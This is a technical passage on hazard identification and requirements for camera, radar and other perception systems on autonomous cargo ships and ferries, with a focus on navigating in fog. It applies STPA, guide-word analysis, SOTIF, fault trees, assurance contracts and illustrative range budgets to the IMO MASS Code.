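Chapter 7 of the Code opens with risks to people on board, the environment and the ship, but leaves out people in other craft. The Code's definition of a hazard covers them, since it includes any threat to human life. An analysis of a camera system should still list them, because a collision endangers a kayaker far more than anyone on the ship.

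The chapter also calls for safeguards made up mainly of independent layers, with more layers where the risk is higher. A designer can count camera and lidar as only one layer against fog and salt, because fog dims both and one wave can leave salt on both windows.

### Choosing the methods

IMO lets the submitter choose the method, but the submitter must justify the format of the results and agree it with the flag state. A footnote lists several methods and standards, including System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands. The list omits ISO 21448 (2022), the road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), although that standard deals most directly with systems that cause harm while working as built.

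No single method covers everything a camera system needs. A workable order is:

| Step | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What must not happen, and which commands could bring it about? | STPA |
| 2 | In what ways can the perception output be wrong? | Deviation analysis with guide words |
| 3 | Which conditions make it wrong when nothing has broken? | Analysis of triggering conditions, as in SOTIF |
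| 4 | Which faults and conditions together defeat all the sensors? | Failure modes analysis and fault trees |
| 5 | What will the team do about each hazard? | Hazard log |

Thales UK, a defence company, combines some of the same methods for naval cameras. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) uses STPA for malfunctions and SOTIF for use in unsuitable environments. The framework requires stricter assurance as human supervision decreases, and it adds health monitoring and watchdogs (timers that detect when software has stopped responding). The summary of Murali's talk gives no hazards or results for perception, so it mainly supports the choice of methods.

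The footnote also lists the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT), which DNV developed for the European Maritime Safety Agency. Its users describe how the ship uses automation, analyse hazards and mitigations, evaluate the risk and then decide how to control it. RBAT could replace STPA in the first step, but the team would still have to examine the detector's output in detail.

### From losses to unsafe commands

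STPA treats accidents as a control problem, so it can find hazards that arise even when every component works. The main guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). The cargo ship's approach to port at 6 knots (3.1 metres per second) can serve as an example.

**Losses and hazards.** The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as the death of anyone on the ship or in another craft. It then lists the hazards, which are states of the ship that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the ship is moving too fast to stop within the distance at which it can detect a small craft. The corresponding safety constraint is that the ship must always be able to stop within that distance. Fog blinding the camera is a cause of the hazard, so it doesn't belong in this list.

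Next, the team draws the control structure, which shows who or what commands what. A shore operator can override the collision avoidance system, which moves the ship by commanding the engine and rudder. Information flows the other way, from the camera, lidar, radar, AIS receiver and visibility sensor to the perception system, and from there to the collision avoidance system.

**Unsafe control actions.** The team takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. For the command "reduce speed to 4 knots", the method's four standard categories give:

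- Not provided: the ship enters a fog bank at 6 knots.
- Provided in the wrong situation: the ship slows in a strong crosswind, and the rudder can no longer hold it in the fairway.
- Too early, too late or out of order: the command comes when a kayak is already closer than the stopping distance.
- Stopped too soon or applied too long: the ship speeds up in a gap between two fog banks.

Finally, the team identifies **causal scenarios**, which explain why each of these could happen. For example, the command to slow down may be missing because the visibility sensor is still in clear air when a fog bank is only 97 seconds ahead, or because the sensor averages its readings over ten minutes, during which the ship travels a nautical mile. The command may also be sent but have no effect if a shore operator has overridden the speed because the radar picture looks empty.

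In the most important scenario, the collision avoidance system mistakes fog for open water, even though no reading is faulty. A detector that finds nothing returns an empty list, whether the water is open or hidden by fog. If the system treats every empty list as open water, nothing prompts it to slow the ship. STPA helps analysts find this error because it makes them compare the controller's process model, the picture of the world it acts on, with the real situation.

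*A Practical Methodology for Safety Assessment of Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Nakashima, 2024) offers three prompts for finding such mismatches: too much trust in the input, too much confidence that a command will have its intended effect, and unfounded assumptions about the situation. The empty list is an example of the first, and assuming that other vessels will keep their course and speed is an example of the third.

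A Finnish study shows how easily an analysis can overlook perception. *Mitigating Unsafe Control Actions in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Farokhi, Basnet and Valdez Banda, 2025) applies STPA to a ship in the Baltic winter. It replaces the usual control diagram with sequence diagrams, which show messages in time order, making late or missing ones easier to spot. One of the study's two hazards is that the ship fails to detect and respond to obstacles in time.

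For perception, they examine one command, the navigation system's request for a sensor scan. They list seven reasons why the system might fail to make this request, including software errors, loss of power, poor maintenance and a broken communication link. All seven would leave the ship without data. The published causes don't include ice on a lens or a low sun behind a boat, which would give the ship wrong data.

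The study considers scans made in unsuitable conditions and derives the requirement that the system request scans only when the environment is suitable. Taken literally, this requirement would stop the lookout in bad weather, which Rule 5 of the collision regulations forbids. A safer requirement would have the ship keep scanning and mark the results as unreliable.

### Guide words for the perception output

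STPA identifies wrong information as a cause but does not list the ways it can be wrong. Chemical engineers have long answered that kind of question with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they apply guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow in a plant.

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, adapted the method to the output of sensors and learned detectors. They dropped "before" and "after", because the order in which a system detects objects matters less than what ends up in its picture of the scene. Below are their ten guide words, with examples from the port approach:

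| Guide word | Deviation in the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant object | A grey kayak in fog |
| Less | Misses several objects | Three of five rowing boats lost in sun glitter |
| Part of | Misses one element of the scene | Detects a tug but not the barge it is towing |
| More | Reports several irrelevant objects | Wave crests reported as buoys |
| As well as | Reports an object that does not exist | A lamp's reflection reported as a boat |
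| Other than | Gives the wrong class | A kayak reported as a buoy |
| Reverse | Gets a direction the wrong way round | An approaching vessel reported as moving away |
| Early | Reports an object sooner than is useful | The ship turns for a ferry still behind the breakwater |
| Late | Reports an object too late to act safely | A kayak first reported at 80 metres |
| Intermittent | Reports an object in some images only | A boat that disappears behind each swell |

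For each deviation, the team records the hazard, the situation, the consequences, the likely causes and any safety requirement that follows. Whether a deviation is hazardous often depends on the situation. Reporting a kayak as a buoy does no harm if the ship keeps well clear of both, but if the software assumes that buoys don't move, the ship may steer into the kayak's path. Missing a towed barge is worse than missing a lone boat of the same size, because the ship might try to pass between the tug and the barge.

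"Intermittent" has no counterpart in the classical list. Molloy and McDermid added it because of malfunctions in real perception systems, and their main example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected an object, but its software kept changing its classification of her in the seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict where she was going. It identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before impact.

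Flickering detections can also delay a ship's response. Suppose a tracker accepts an object after three detections in a row, at two images per second. With a detection in every image, that takes 1.5 seconds. If the detector finds the kayak in half the images at random, it takes 14 images on average, or 7 seconds. The ship then travels 22 metres instead of 5 before the tracker accepts the kayak, which leaves it 17 metres less in which to stop.

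The method has two weaknesses for ships. Several guide words overlap, as Molloy and McDermid acknowledge, so a team can record the same misses and false reports repeatedly. More seriously, they analyse each type of sensor separately and leave common causes to future work. The camera table may list lidar as the safeguard against fog while the lidar table lists the camera, and a team would notice this only by comparing the tables.

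### Conditions that trigger a hazard

The guide words describe wrong outputs, and the next step is to find the conditions that produce them. ISO 21448 provides a structure for this. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* (Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a vehicle that perceives lanes inadequately. Snow covers a kerb, and the vehicle drives over it while people are waiting at a bus stop.

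The same structure works for a ship:

1. The detector's training images contain few boats with the sun behind them. This is a functional insufficiency, a limitation in the system's performance or its specification.
2. The ship turns into the fairway with the sun ahead and 16 degrees high, just outside the excluded range in the draft domain. This is the triggering condition.
3. The detector misses a rowing boat, and the ship keeps its speed. This is the hazardous behaviour.
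4. The distance to the boat falls below the safe minimum. This is the hazard.
5. The rower faces backwards and has not noticed the ship. This is the scenario condition, which turns the hazard into a collision.

Each link suggests a different remedy. The developer can train the detector on backlit boats, widen the sun limit, slow the ship whenever the sun is ahead, or sound a horn for the rower. Ahlbrecht and colleagues point out that STPA lists both the insufficiency and the triggering condition under "causal factors". A team that uses STPA alone may therefore write down "glare" and never ask what makes this particular detector vulnerable to it. The researchers also note that STPA has no systematic way to describe operating conditions. For the cargo ship, the team can use the design domain for this, applying the guide words to each of its parameters at the limit and just inside it.

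ISO/PAS 21448 (2019), the forerunner of the standard, treats triggering events for algorithms separately from those for sensors and actuators. The distinction is useful for cameras. Glare that saturates the pixels destroys information that training cannot recover. An unfamiliar type of boat may be sharp in the image but go unrecognised, a problem that more training data could solve.

Several things have to change before the standard fits ships. It counts only physical injury as harm, but the MASS Code also covers property and the environment, so analysts must also count harms such as oil spills. Nakashima adds that accident data is hard to pool because shipyards build each ship as a unique product. A car maker can learn from thousands of identical vehicles. The collision regulations don't cover every encounter, so analysts have to decide what correct behaviour would have been. Several people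 handle a ship's lookout, navigation, engine maintenance and mooring, and some of them may move ashore, whereas a car has only one driver to replace.

Ships also have no lanes, so encounters vary continuously in speed and angle. Nakashima took one scenario from an STPA, in which a sensor limitation makes another vessel appear suddenly on a collision course in open water, and simulated 200 versions of it. The other vessel's speed ranged from 8 to 12 knots, with the collision point one nautical mile ahead of the autonomous ship. A statistical model estimated the results for cases between the simulated ones. The ships had to be shown, with 99.5% confidence, to stay at least 100 metres apart.

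When the software had the exact angle to the other vessel, the distance was sufficient across most of the range and smallest for fast vessels at small angles. With a small random error in the angle, several encounters at less than 90 degrees failed the test. Nakashima proposes treating such encounters as outside the design domain, with a fallback such as human intervention. Simulation can thus turn a listed hazard into a numerical limit. But a ship can't choose the angle at which others approach, so excluding these encounters only helps if the ship can recognise one early enough for someone to intervene. The simulation also left out weather, so its results don't cover fog.

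### Faults, and causes that several sensors share

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) addresses broken and worn parts. It goes through a system part by part and records how each can fail, how anyone would notice, and what would follow. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) applies FMEA to failures in the software modules of autonomous ships, including data, timing and logic failures, and combines the results with those of STPA. For the camera, FMEA would cover a loose bracket, dead pixels and a stuck shutter.

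FMEA considers failures one at a time, while a fault tree shows how they combine. The tree starts from an unwanted event, such as "no sensor detects the kayak in time", and works down through AND and OR gates to the basic causes. A minimal cut set is a combination of causes that is enough to produce the event, but would not be if any one of them were removed.

A fault tree that includes only sensor faults gives a false sense of safety. Suppose the camera, lidar and radar each fail independently for one hour in a thousand. All three are then out together for one hour in a billion. Now suppose that fog thick enough to hide a kayak from both camera and lidar occurs in 2% of hours, and that the radar misses half of all kayaks. If kayakers went out as often in fog as in clear weather, 1% of kayaks would go undetected, ten million times the first figure. Even if 99 in 100 kayakers stayed home in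 fog, the difference would be a factor of 100,000. These figures are invented, but with any realistic ones the fog branch accounts for most of the risk.

*A Parallel STPA–FTA Risk Assessment Framework for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Voutzoulidis and Tigkas, 2026) applies STPA and fault tree analysis in parallel to a remotely supervised cargo ship in heavy North Sea traffic. Both analyses use the same description of the system, so a reader can trace an unsafe command to the basic events behind it. Two of the eight hazards listed directly concern perception: an incomplete or incorrect picture of the traffic, and continued operation outside the design domain when nobody has noticed that the sensors have degraded.

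The study then lists 55 unsafe control actions, 33 by the ship's navigation system and 22 by the shore centre. Sensors don't issue commands, so perception appears only as a cause of these actions, mainly in a scenario where an incomplete traffic picture delays an avoiding manoeuvre. Reduced visibility appears in only one of the 55, in which the shore centre fails to restrict the ship's speed or behaviour.

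For the perception branch, the study gives eight representative minimal cut sets. Seven are single events, such as a radar failure, loss of AIS reception or a delay in combining sensor data. The eighth combines dense traffic with a limited ability to tell targets apart. None mentions fog or cameras. Taken literally, these cut sets imply that losing AIS would be enough to cause a collision, which can't be right for a ship that also has radar. The tree shows how failures connect, but it doesn't yet represent how one sensor can compensate for another, so it can't show when fog prevents this.

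Voutzoulidis and Tigkas don't calculate probabilities, because reliable data for these functions don't exist. They checked their results for consistency, but did not use an expert workshop, simulation or trials. The study is good evidence that the two methods can share one model, but weak evidence about which perception hazards matter most.

### A hazard log

The results go in the hazard log. Each entry also needs an owner, a status and a link to the evidence that the safeguard works, because the Code calls for verification of every safeguard the assessment relies on. The short log below is for the cargo ship, whose camera is assumed to be 10 metres above the water.

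| Hazard and cause | Effect on the output | Effect on the ship | Candidate safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fog bank** ahead while the visibility sensor is in clear air | Kayak missing; the empty list looks like open water | Holds 6 knots towards the kayak | Report how far the system can detect a kayak in each direction; limit speed to match |
| **Sun glare** from a low sun ahead | Boats missing in the glitter; lens flare reported as objects | Keeps going, or turns for objects that don't exist | Time arrivals to avoid it; mark the affected sector as unobserved |
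| **Salted lens** after days of spray without rain | Confidence falls for all objects, and distant ones disappear first | Reacts a little later each day, with no alarm | Wash the lens; check contrast against the painted mark before entering port |
| **Misaligned camera** after vibration loosens its bracket and it sags by 0.5 degrees | A craft 300 metres away appears to be about 400 metres away | Starts to slow about half a minute late | Check alignment against charted landmarks; compare distances with radar |
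| **Unlisted floating object**, such as a drifting container, absent from the training data | No detection, or the wrong class | Strikes it, or passes too close | Add a detector for anything that is not water, whatever its class |

The Code ranks removing a hazard above mitigating it. Timing arrivals to avoid the low sun comes closest to removal, while washing the lens only makes the hazard rarer. The detector for unlisted objects reports everything that isn't water, including foam, seaweed and birds. Too many false reports can make the ship stop in the fairway, which is also a hazard.

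One hazard in the log can also disable the safeguard against another. A system that measures distance from the visible horizon can correct for a sagging camera, because the horizon shifts in the image along with everything else. Fog hides the horizon and may also hide the landmarks used for the alignment check. The half-degree error then goes uncorrected when the ship has the least distance to spare. A log with one line per hazard doesn't show these interactions, so the team should check which other hazards would disable each safeguard.

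### How analysts miss hazards

Developers can miss hazards by deciding too early which components matter. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework* uses case studies of road vehicles to argue that flaws in perception can have serious consequences even in components rated as not safety-critical. The 2026 paper therefore recommends applying standards on faults, intended functionality and AI to all components. On a ship, the software that masks out land might get a low rating because it seems only to tidy the display, but it can also hide a boat leaving its berth.

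Analysts also make simple mistakes. Molloy and McDermid's table for automatic emergency braking wrongly lists early braking as the effect of a radar overestimating the distance to the car in front. The brakes would act too late, which is the dangerous case. A second reader might catch such an error, and a basic simulation would reveal it.

Vague wording also hides hazards. The phrase "perception degradation" doesn't prompt anyone to check the sun's angle or the salt on the lens. Which hazards are found also depends on who takes part. A software engineer may not know that a tug can be towing a barge 200 metres behind it, and a pilot may not know that a detector can stop detecting a boat that turns end-on.

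Records of real events can fill some of these gaps, as the guide word "intermittent" shows. Near-miss reports from crewed ships help identify dangerous situations, such as boats that cut across a fairway. They contain little information about detectors, because the lookouts were human. Nakashima also notes that someone has to work out the causal factors in accident databases by hand.

An autonomous ship can collect better records itself by saving the raw images and radar data whenever one sensor reports an object that another misses, or whenever another vessel comes closer than a set distance. But if every sensor misses a kayak, the kayak won't trigger a recording. Only an independent check, such as a port camera or a person on board, can reveal that miss.

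During sea trials, a crew on the bridge can note every craft it sees, for later comparison with the detector's output. Under the MASS Code, a ship can operate on a provisional certificate while its testing continues, with extra safeguards that the final design won't have. The crew can be one of these safeguards, since it can take over if necessary.

Trials are short, however, and a hazard that arises once a year on average has only an 8% chance of appearing in 30 days. At least one of six ships in service for a year would almost certainly meet it, and the others could learn from that if their operators share records and the ships are similar enough. Twomey, in a doctoral thesis on maritime autonomy, argues for this kind of reason that hazard identification has to continue throughout a system's life. Under the Code, the affected part of the risk assessment should be repeated only if the initial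 assumptions, systems or equipment change in a way that alters the ship's documented concept of operations. A new type of paddleboard in the harbour doesn't change the ship's equipment, and the operator might not think of it as a change at all.

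## Turning a claim about navigating in fog into component requirements

The hazard log for the small cargo ship lists safeguards, such as limiting speed to match how far away the system can detect a kayak, but it lacks the numbers needed to build them. The radar maker needs a detection range, the team training the detector needs a tolerable miss rate, and the programmers of the collision avoidance system need to know how far off a reported position can be. These numbers should all follow from the single claim that the ship keeps a safe distance from other craft while approaching port in fog.

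In the example below, fog means visibility of 500 metres at the 5% threshold. The draft design domain for the ship's camera system only covers visibility down to 1,000 metres, so the ship is already in a degraded state and relies mainly on its other sensors.

### What chapter 16 expects

Chapter 16 of IMO's MASS Code sets a goal, safe navigation, and divides it into functional requirements, most of which come with "expected performances". A ship meets a functional requirement if its design meets all the expected performances. Alternatively, reviewers can confirm that parts of the design comply with other IMO instruments, in which case only the remaining parts have to meet the expected performances.

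| Section | Functional requirement | Expected performances that matter in fog | What the designer must quantify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.3.2 General | Navigation systems keep working in the conditions of the operational envelope | If the autonomous system fails, the ship can still operate safely by other means | The thickest fog in the envelope |
| 16.4.2 Situational awareness | Awareness is adequate for safe navigation | Continuous monitoring of all necessary information; prediction of what happens next | Detection range, miss rate, position error |
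| 16.4.3 Collision and grounding avoidance | The ship has a means to act in accordance with COLREG | Timely decisions within safe operating limits; no new intolerable risk | Time from detection to completed turn; minimum distance |
| 16.5 Override | People can take over from wherever they can control navigation | Simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides | Time an operator needs to understand the traffic |

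The last column is the hardest to fill in, and IMO leaves it entirely to the designer. Its wording does require that the avoiding action not create another intolerable risk, so a ship can't avoid a freighter by turning onto a sandbank. In a narrow fairway, slowing down may be the only action left. An override by the shore operator also helps less in fog than on a clear day, because fog obscures the operator's camera picture as much as the software's.

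The option of relying on other IMO instruments is more useful for radar than for cameras, because international performance standards for ship radar specify detection ranges. With the antenna 15 metres up and no clutter, the radar has to show a 10-metre vessel at 3 nautical miles. A designer can therefore cite an approved radar as part of the argument, but has to build the part about learned camera detectors from scratch because they have no equivalent standard.

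### Contracts between the parts of a ferry

DNV has broken claims down into component requirements in this way for a small passenger ferry. The reference case in DNV's *Autonomous urban mobility* was milliAmpere 2, a pilot ferry owned by the Norwegian university NTNU, together with a mobility system from the company Zeabuz. The ferry crosses on a fixed path and avoids other craft by changing its speed.

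Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024), in *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design*, wrote an assurance contract for each main component. A contract pairs a guarantee with the assumptions under which it holds:

K = (A, G)

The component satisfies the contract K if G is true whenever every assumption in A is true. If any assumption is false, the component can do anything without breaking the contract.

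The team derived its assumptions using STPA, a hazard analysis method. The motion planner could fail to give a command, order too high or too low a speed, or send the ferry to the wrong position or heading. The team assigned each cause of these failures to a contract according to its source. A wrongly configured route became an assumption about whoever deploys the ferry. Wrong information about obstacles became an assumption for the planner and a matching guarantee for the perception system. The team treated causes in the positioning system, which moves the ferry, the same way. Causes inside the planner need a separate analysis.

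| Component | Assumptions | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Ferry | About its environment; left for later rounds | Keeps a safe minimum distance from obstacles |
| Perception | Obstacles have the properties and behaviour relevant to the location | Supplies position, speed, heading, course and size for all obstacles, and the ferry's own state |
| Motion planning | Valid route and minimum distance; all obstacle data; all data on the ferry; accurate manoeuvring | Gives the next command that keeps the ferry safe, allowing for errors in perception and positioning |
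| Positioning | Receives a command | Moves the ferry as ordered |
| Ferry deployer | None listed | Sets a valid route and minimum distance |

The planner is responsible for meeting the ferry's overall guarantee, and it has to allow for the limits of the other components. Even a planner with excellent avoidance manoeuvres would be useless if it needed perfect positions.

The 2024 contracts omit details needed for use in fog. They require data "within a minimum (agreed) accuracy" without giving a figure, and the outline DNV published a year later drops the phrase. The perception contract also guarantees data on *all* obstacles, which no camera or radar can deliver. Its only assumption is about the obstacles, and it doesn't mention visibility, low sun or salt on the lens.

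A weaker guarantee that remains true in fog is more useful than one that assumes visibility of at least 1,000 metres. Adding that assumption is easy and protects the supplier of the perception system, but it doesn't help the ship, because nobody can guarantee the weather. The system could, for example, guarantee to detect vessels over 10 metres long at a stated distance, and to report whenever that distance shrinks so that the planner can slow the ship.

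### Questions for each contract and each link

The contracts also have to fit together. Engineers call the link between one component's guarantee and another's assumption a refinement. In *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025) assess the risk of contracts and refinements separately, with one question for each.

Checking a contract means asking whether its guarantee could fail even though all its assumptions are true. For example, the ship's radar may be working perfectly, with a tug well within range, and still merge the tug's echo with that of the quay behind it.

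Checking a link between two components means asking whether the first could keep its guarantee while the second's assumption is false. Suppose the perception system measures distance from the radar mast, which stands 80 metres behind the bow, and the planner treats the figure as the distance from the bow. Both suppliers have done what their documents promise, but a ship reported at 820 metres is only 740 metres from the bow. At a closing speed of 16 knots, that leaves about 10 seconds less to act than the planner calculates. Testing either component alone would not reveal the mismatch.

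McGeorge and Glomsrud arrived at this division after failing to write a single assurance case for the ferry's safe navigation. They had used a software tool that traced confidence from each piece of evidence up to the top claim, but the argument needed too many elements, with too many dependencies between them. Several companies were also responsible for different parts, and they didn't necessarily want to show each other all their details.

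The team therefore gave each contract and each link its own module. A radar maker can keep its test methods in its own module and show others only its assumptions and guarantees. The team could also begin with the navigation software, where uncertainty was greatest, and leave aside the internals of the positioning system, which is complex but has a proven record.

In their 2024 paper, McGeorge and Glomsrud explain how modules limit the work needed after a change. If the operator fits a new radar, the team has to redo the radar's module and check its link to the planner. The planner's module can stay as it is as long as its assumptions still hold. If the new radar doesn't meet the planner's assumption, either its maker has to improve it or the assumption has to change. In the example below, if the planner needs ships to be detected at 820 metres and the radar detects them at only 700, the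 parties would have to shorten the ship's response by 15 seconds or reduce the closing speed by 3 knots.

A computer can do part of the checking. In *Towards contract-based verification for autonomous vessels* (2023), Smogeli and colleagues wrote contracts for an autonomous passenger ferry in the language of Z3, an automated theorem prover. Such a program would immediately detect the mismatch between 700 and 820 metres. Sea trials are still needed to test whether the radar detects ships at 700 metres in a rainy estuary.

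The ferry case is good evidence that engineers can write contracts for a real vessel and that the method exposes dependencies. The contracts contain no distances or miss rates, so the case does not yet show how well the ferry's perception system performs.

### A range budget for two ships

The budget starts with the distance at which the cargo ship must detect another ship. Everything in it is illustrative, including the 75 seconds and the margin.

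Suppose the cargo ship is still doing 8 knots in the outer fairway, and another ship is coming straight at it, also at 8 knots. They close at 16 knots, or 8.2 metres per second. The cargo ship needs 15 seconds to confirm that the echo is a ship, 5 seconds to choose a manoeuvre and 55 seconds to turn clear. At the end of that, the two ships should still be at least 200 metres apart. The required detection range is

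R = closing speed × response time + margin = 8.2 × 75 + 200 ≈ 820 metres

This treats the closing speed as constant, although it falls somewhat during the turn.

In visibility of 500 metres, an object 820 metres away keeps 0.7% of its contrast, so a camera has no realistic chance of detecting it. Slowing down doesn't solve the problem. If the cargo ship lies stopped in the fairway and needs the same 75 seconds to get out of the way, the other ship still closes at 4.1 metres per second, and the required range is about 510 metres. A black hull at that distance keeps 4.7% of its contrast, just under the threshold that defines visibility. A grey hull keeps much less, and a safety argument can't assume that every approaching ship is black.

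The camera performs poorly even at the limit of its design domain. When visibility is 1,000 metres, a hull 820 metres away retains only 8.6% of its clear-air contrast, so it needs a clear-air contrast of at least 58% to stay above 5% at that distance. The draft domain should set a higher minimum visibility, or the ship should go slower when visibility is near 1,000 metres.

For ships, the claim has to rest on radar, and radar can probably support it. The 3 nautical miles in the performance standards are nearly seven times the range required in the budget. Smooth water, which often comes with fog, reduces this margin. Ocean Navigator, a trade magazine, explains that the direct echo and the one reflected from the water can cancel each other, which cuts the maximum range for a pleasure boat in flat water to roughly a third. A third of 3 nautical miles is 1,850 metres, still more than twice the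 required range.

The budget also depends on how fast other vessels go. The required range rises to about 970 metres if the oncoming ship does 12 knots, and to nearly 1.5 kilometres if it is a motorboat doing 25 knots. The contract should therefore include the speed of other traffic among its assumptions, and someone has to check that vessels in the fairway don't exceed the assumed speed.

### The gap for small craft

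Kayaks are slower than ships but much harder to detect. Suppose a kayak approaches at 1.2 metres per second and the accepted margin is 50 metres. At 8 knots with a 75-second response, the cargo ship has to detect the kayak at 450 metres. At 4 knots with the same response time, 295 metres is enough. Cutting the response to 60 seconds as well would reduce the distance to 245 metres.

There is little evidence that radar can detect a kayak at such distances. Navtech Radar's *Object detection from a small Vessel* describes a trial in which the company's radar, on a 6.2-metre boat, could adequately resolve a swimmer, a kayaker and a paddleboarder at up to 250 metres. That is only 5 metres more than the slowest case requires. The trial was also the maker's own demonstration, and no miss rate is given. Sea trials in *Small RCS Marine Surface Craft and their Radar Detection* (2009) suggest that detection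 may be less dependable, because the echoes of small craft varied widely on real water and a small boat made of poorly reflecting material returns very little by itself.

Radar settings matter too. Marine Technology Magazine (2026) warns that settings which suppress false detections in heavy rain may also hide a real target.

The camera can't fill the gap. In 500 metres of visibility, a bright yellow kayak with 60% contrast reaches the 5% mark at 415 metres, while a grey one with 10% contrast reaches it at 115. Turning the range budget around gives the highest speed that a given detection range allows:

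own speed = (R − margin) / response time − speed of the other craft

For the grey kayak, this is (115 − 50) / 60 − 1.2, which is slightly below zero, so a ship that relies on its camera has no safe speed in this case.

One solution is to make the port a party to the contracts and have it guarantee that no kayaks or rowing boats are in the fairway when visibility is below 1,000 metres. A rule against kayaks can fail if someone ignores it or if fog arrives while people are already out, so the port would need patrols or its own sensors to support the guarantee. Without these or a better onboard sensor, the claim has to exclude small craft. A claim about "other craft" is hard to defend if it leaves out the people most likely to die.

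### Requirements on the perception system

Specifying a detection range isn't enough, because a radar can detect a ship at 820 metres and then lose it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a study of road vehicles, shows why an average miss rate is also a poor requirement. In its example, a car approaches a stopped one. The moving car's tracker drops the stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more lead to a crash. A detector that misses one image in ten at random will almost never miss 14 in a row. But fog banks and glare produce consecutive misses, and a detector that misses 14 consecutive images out of every 140 causes the crash with the same average miss rate.

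The ship's radar has fewer chances to detect a vessel. If its antenna turns once every 2.5 seconds, it makes six sweeps in 12.5 seconds. Suppose the tracker confirms a vessel once it has appeared in four of them. A vessel that appears in 90% of sweeps is then confirmed on time in 98% of cases, and one that appears in half of them in only 34%. This assumes that misses are independent, so the true figure may be lower for a small boat that disappears behind successive waves.

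Position errors matter mainly because the tracker calculates speed from position measurements. The oncoming ship is about 700 metres away when the tracker confirms it, and the two ships would meet in 85 seconds. If the estimate of the oncoming ship's sideways speed is off by 0.5 metres per second, the predicted closest distance is off by about 40 metres, which is acceptable when the planner's margin is 200 metres.

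At this range, a random bearing error of one degree shifts the other ship's measured position about 13 metres to one side. Fitting a straight line through six such positions gives a speed error of roughly 1.2 metres per second, which puts the predicted position about 100 metres off. Waiting for 11 sweeps would reduce the speed error to 0.5 metres per second, but that takes 25 seconds and the time budget is 15. To get the same speed error within 15 seconds, the error in each position has to be about 5 metres, or 0.4 degrees. Because the accuracy required depends on the delay allowed, a contract that fixes them separately may be impossible to meet.

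The planner also needs an accurate estimate of the error. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026) describes a planner that calculates which relative velocities would lead to a collision. These form a cone around the direction of the other ship, and the planner widens the cone to allow for the stated errors in position and velocity. For a 200-metre margin when the other ship is 700 metres away, the cone extends 17 degrees to each side. A 40-metre position error widens this to 20 degrees, and a 100-metre error to 25. The ship may therefore pass too close if the perception system understates its errors, and the planner may rule out every course in the fairway if the system overstates them.

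The perception system must also report how confident it is that apparently empty water is empty. The hazard log already includes a requirement to report the current detection range in each direction, and the speed formula converts that range into a speed limit.

For the cargo ship in 500 metres of visibility, these arguments give the following draft:

| Property | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
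| Range for vessels over 10 m | First detection at 820 m or more, measured from the bow |
| Range for kayaks | 245 m or more, at 4 knots and with a 60-second response |
| Missed detections | Vessel appears in at least 90% of sweeps; five or more misses in a row in at most 1 approach in 1,000 |
| Position error | Random sideways error of at most 5 m at 700 to 820 m |
| Delay | Confirmed track within 15 s of the first echo; a time stamp on every position |
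| Confidence | The stated error region contains the true position in 95% of reports; current detection range reported for each direction |

The time stamp is needed because the ships move 16 metres closer in two seconds. If a two-second-old position is presented as current, it is wrong by three times the allowed position error.

### Testing the planner with imperfect perception

A simulator can show how much error the planner tolerates, and the results can replace some of the guesses in the draft. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025) did this at DNV in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*. Their simulator starts from the true position, speed and heading of the other ship, adds errors and passes the result to a collision avoidance program. The program picks a manoeuvre, a simple model of a ferry carries it out, and the new positions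 go into the next step. This closed loop matters because a bad manoeuvre changes the program's later inputs.

The tests covered one crossing and one head-on encounter in open, calm water. Errors in the other ship's position followed a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve around the true value. Each encounter was run 1,000 times for each size of error.

| Encounter | Mean closest distance without errors | Mean closest distance with errors | Standard deviation of the position error |
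|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 358 m | About 330 m | 8 m or more |
| Head-on | 374 m | About 365 m | Above 15 m |

The loss is 8% in the crossing and about 2% head-on. Small errors had an effect in the crossing, but errors below 5 metres had no effect head-on. A requirement based only on the head-on case would therefore be too loose.

The ship also made more course changes of over 10 degrees as the errors grew. Even with perfect information, it made about seven in the crossing encounter and about three in the head-on one. Løvoll and colleagues attributed the seven to a weakness in the avoidance program. The collision regulations call for few and obvious manoeuvres, so that the other ship's crew can tell what is happening.

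The loss of 28 metres is a poor guide to the effect of fog because it assumes Gaussian errors. With Gaussian errors, the other ship is always on the list, and its reported position scatters around the right place. A tracker can reduce such errors by averaging. For example, the mean of 16 independent readings with an error of 20 metres each has an error of 5 metres. A ship hidden in fog has no reported position to average, and it stays missing from one image to the next because the fog is still there.

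When two ships approach head-on at 8 knots each, a first detection at 820 metres leaves 75 seconds before they are 200 metres apart. A first detection at 500 metres leaves 36 seconds, and one at 300 metres leaves 12. A ship that needs 60 seconds to decide and turn has too little time in the last two cases, however accurate the position is once it arrives. To represent fog, the simulator would have to keep the other ship off its list of detections until it is close, drop it for several sweeps at a time, and weaken the camera and lidar together.

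Løvoll and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't base their errors on measurements from real sensors, and they plan to add typical sensor failures. Adding them looks feasible because the tracker can already predict the path of a ship that goes undetected for a while.

The assurance case also needs a measure of how often the ship came within 200 metres, which a mean closest distance of 330 metres doesn't provide. Glomsrud and colleagues set three conditions for simulation evidence in general: the tests cover enough situations, the results match the acceptance criteria, and the simulator represents the component's surroundings well enough. The DNV experiment demonstrates a method that could meet these conditions, but two encounters in calm water without any missed ships don't meet them for a port in fog.

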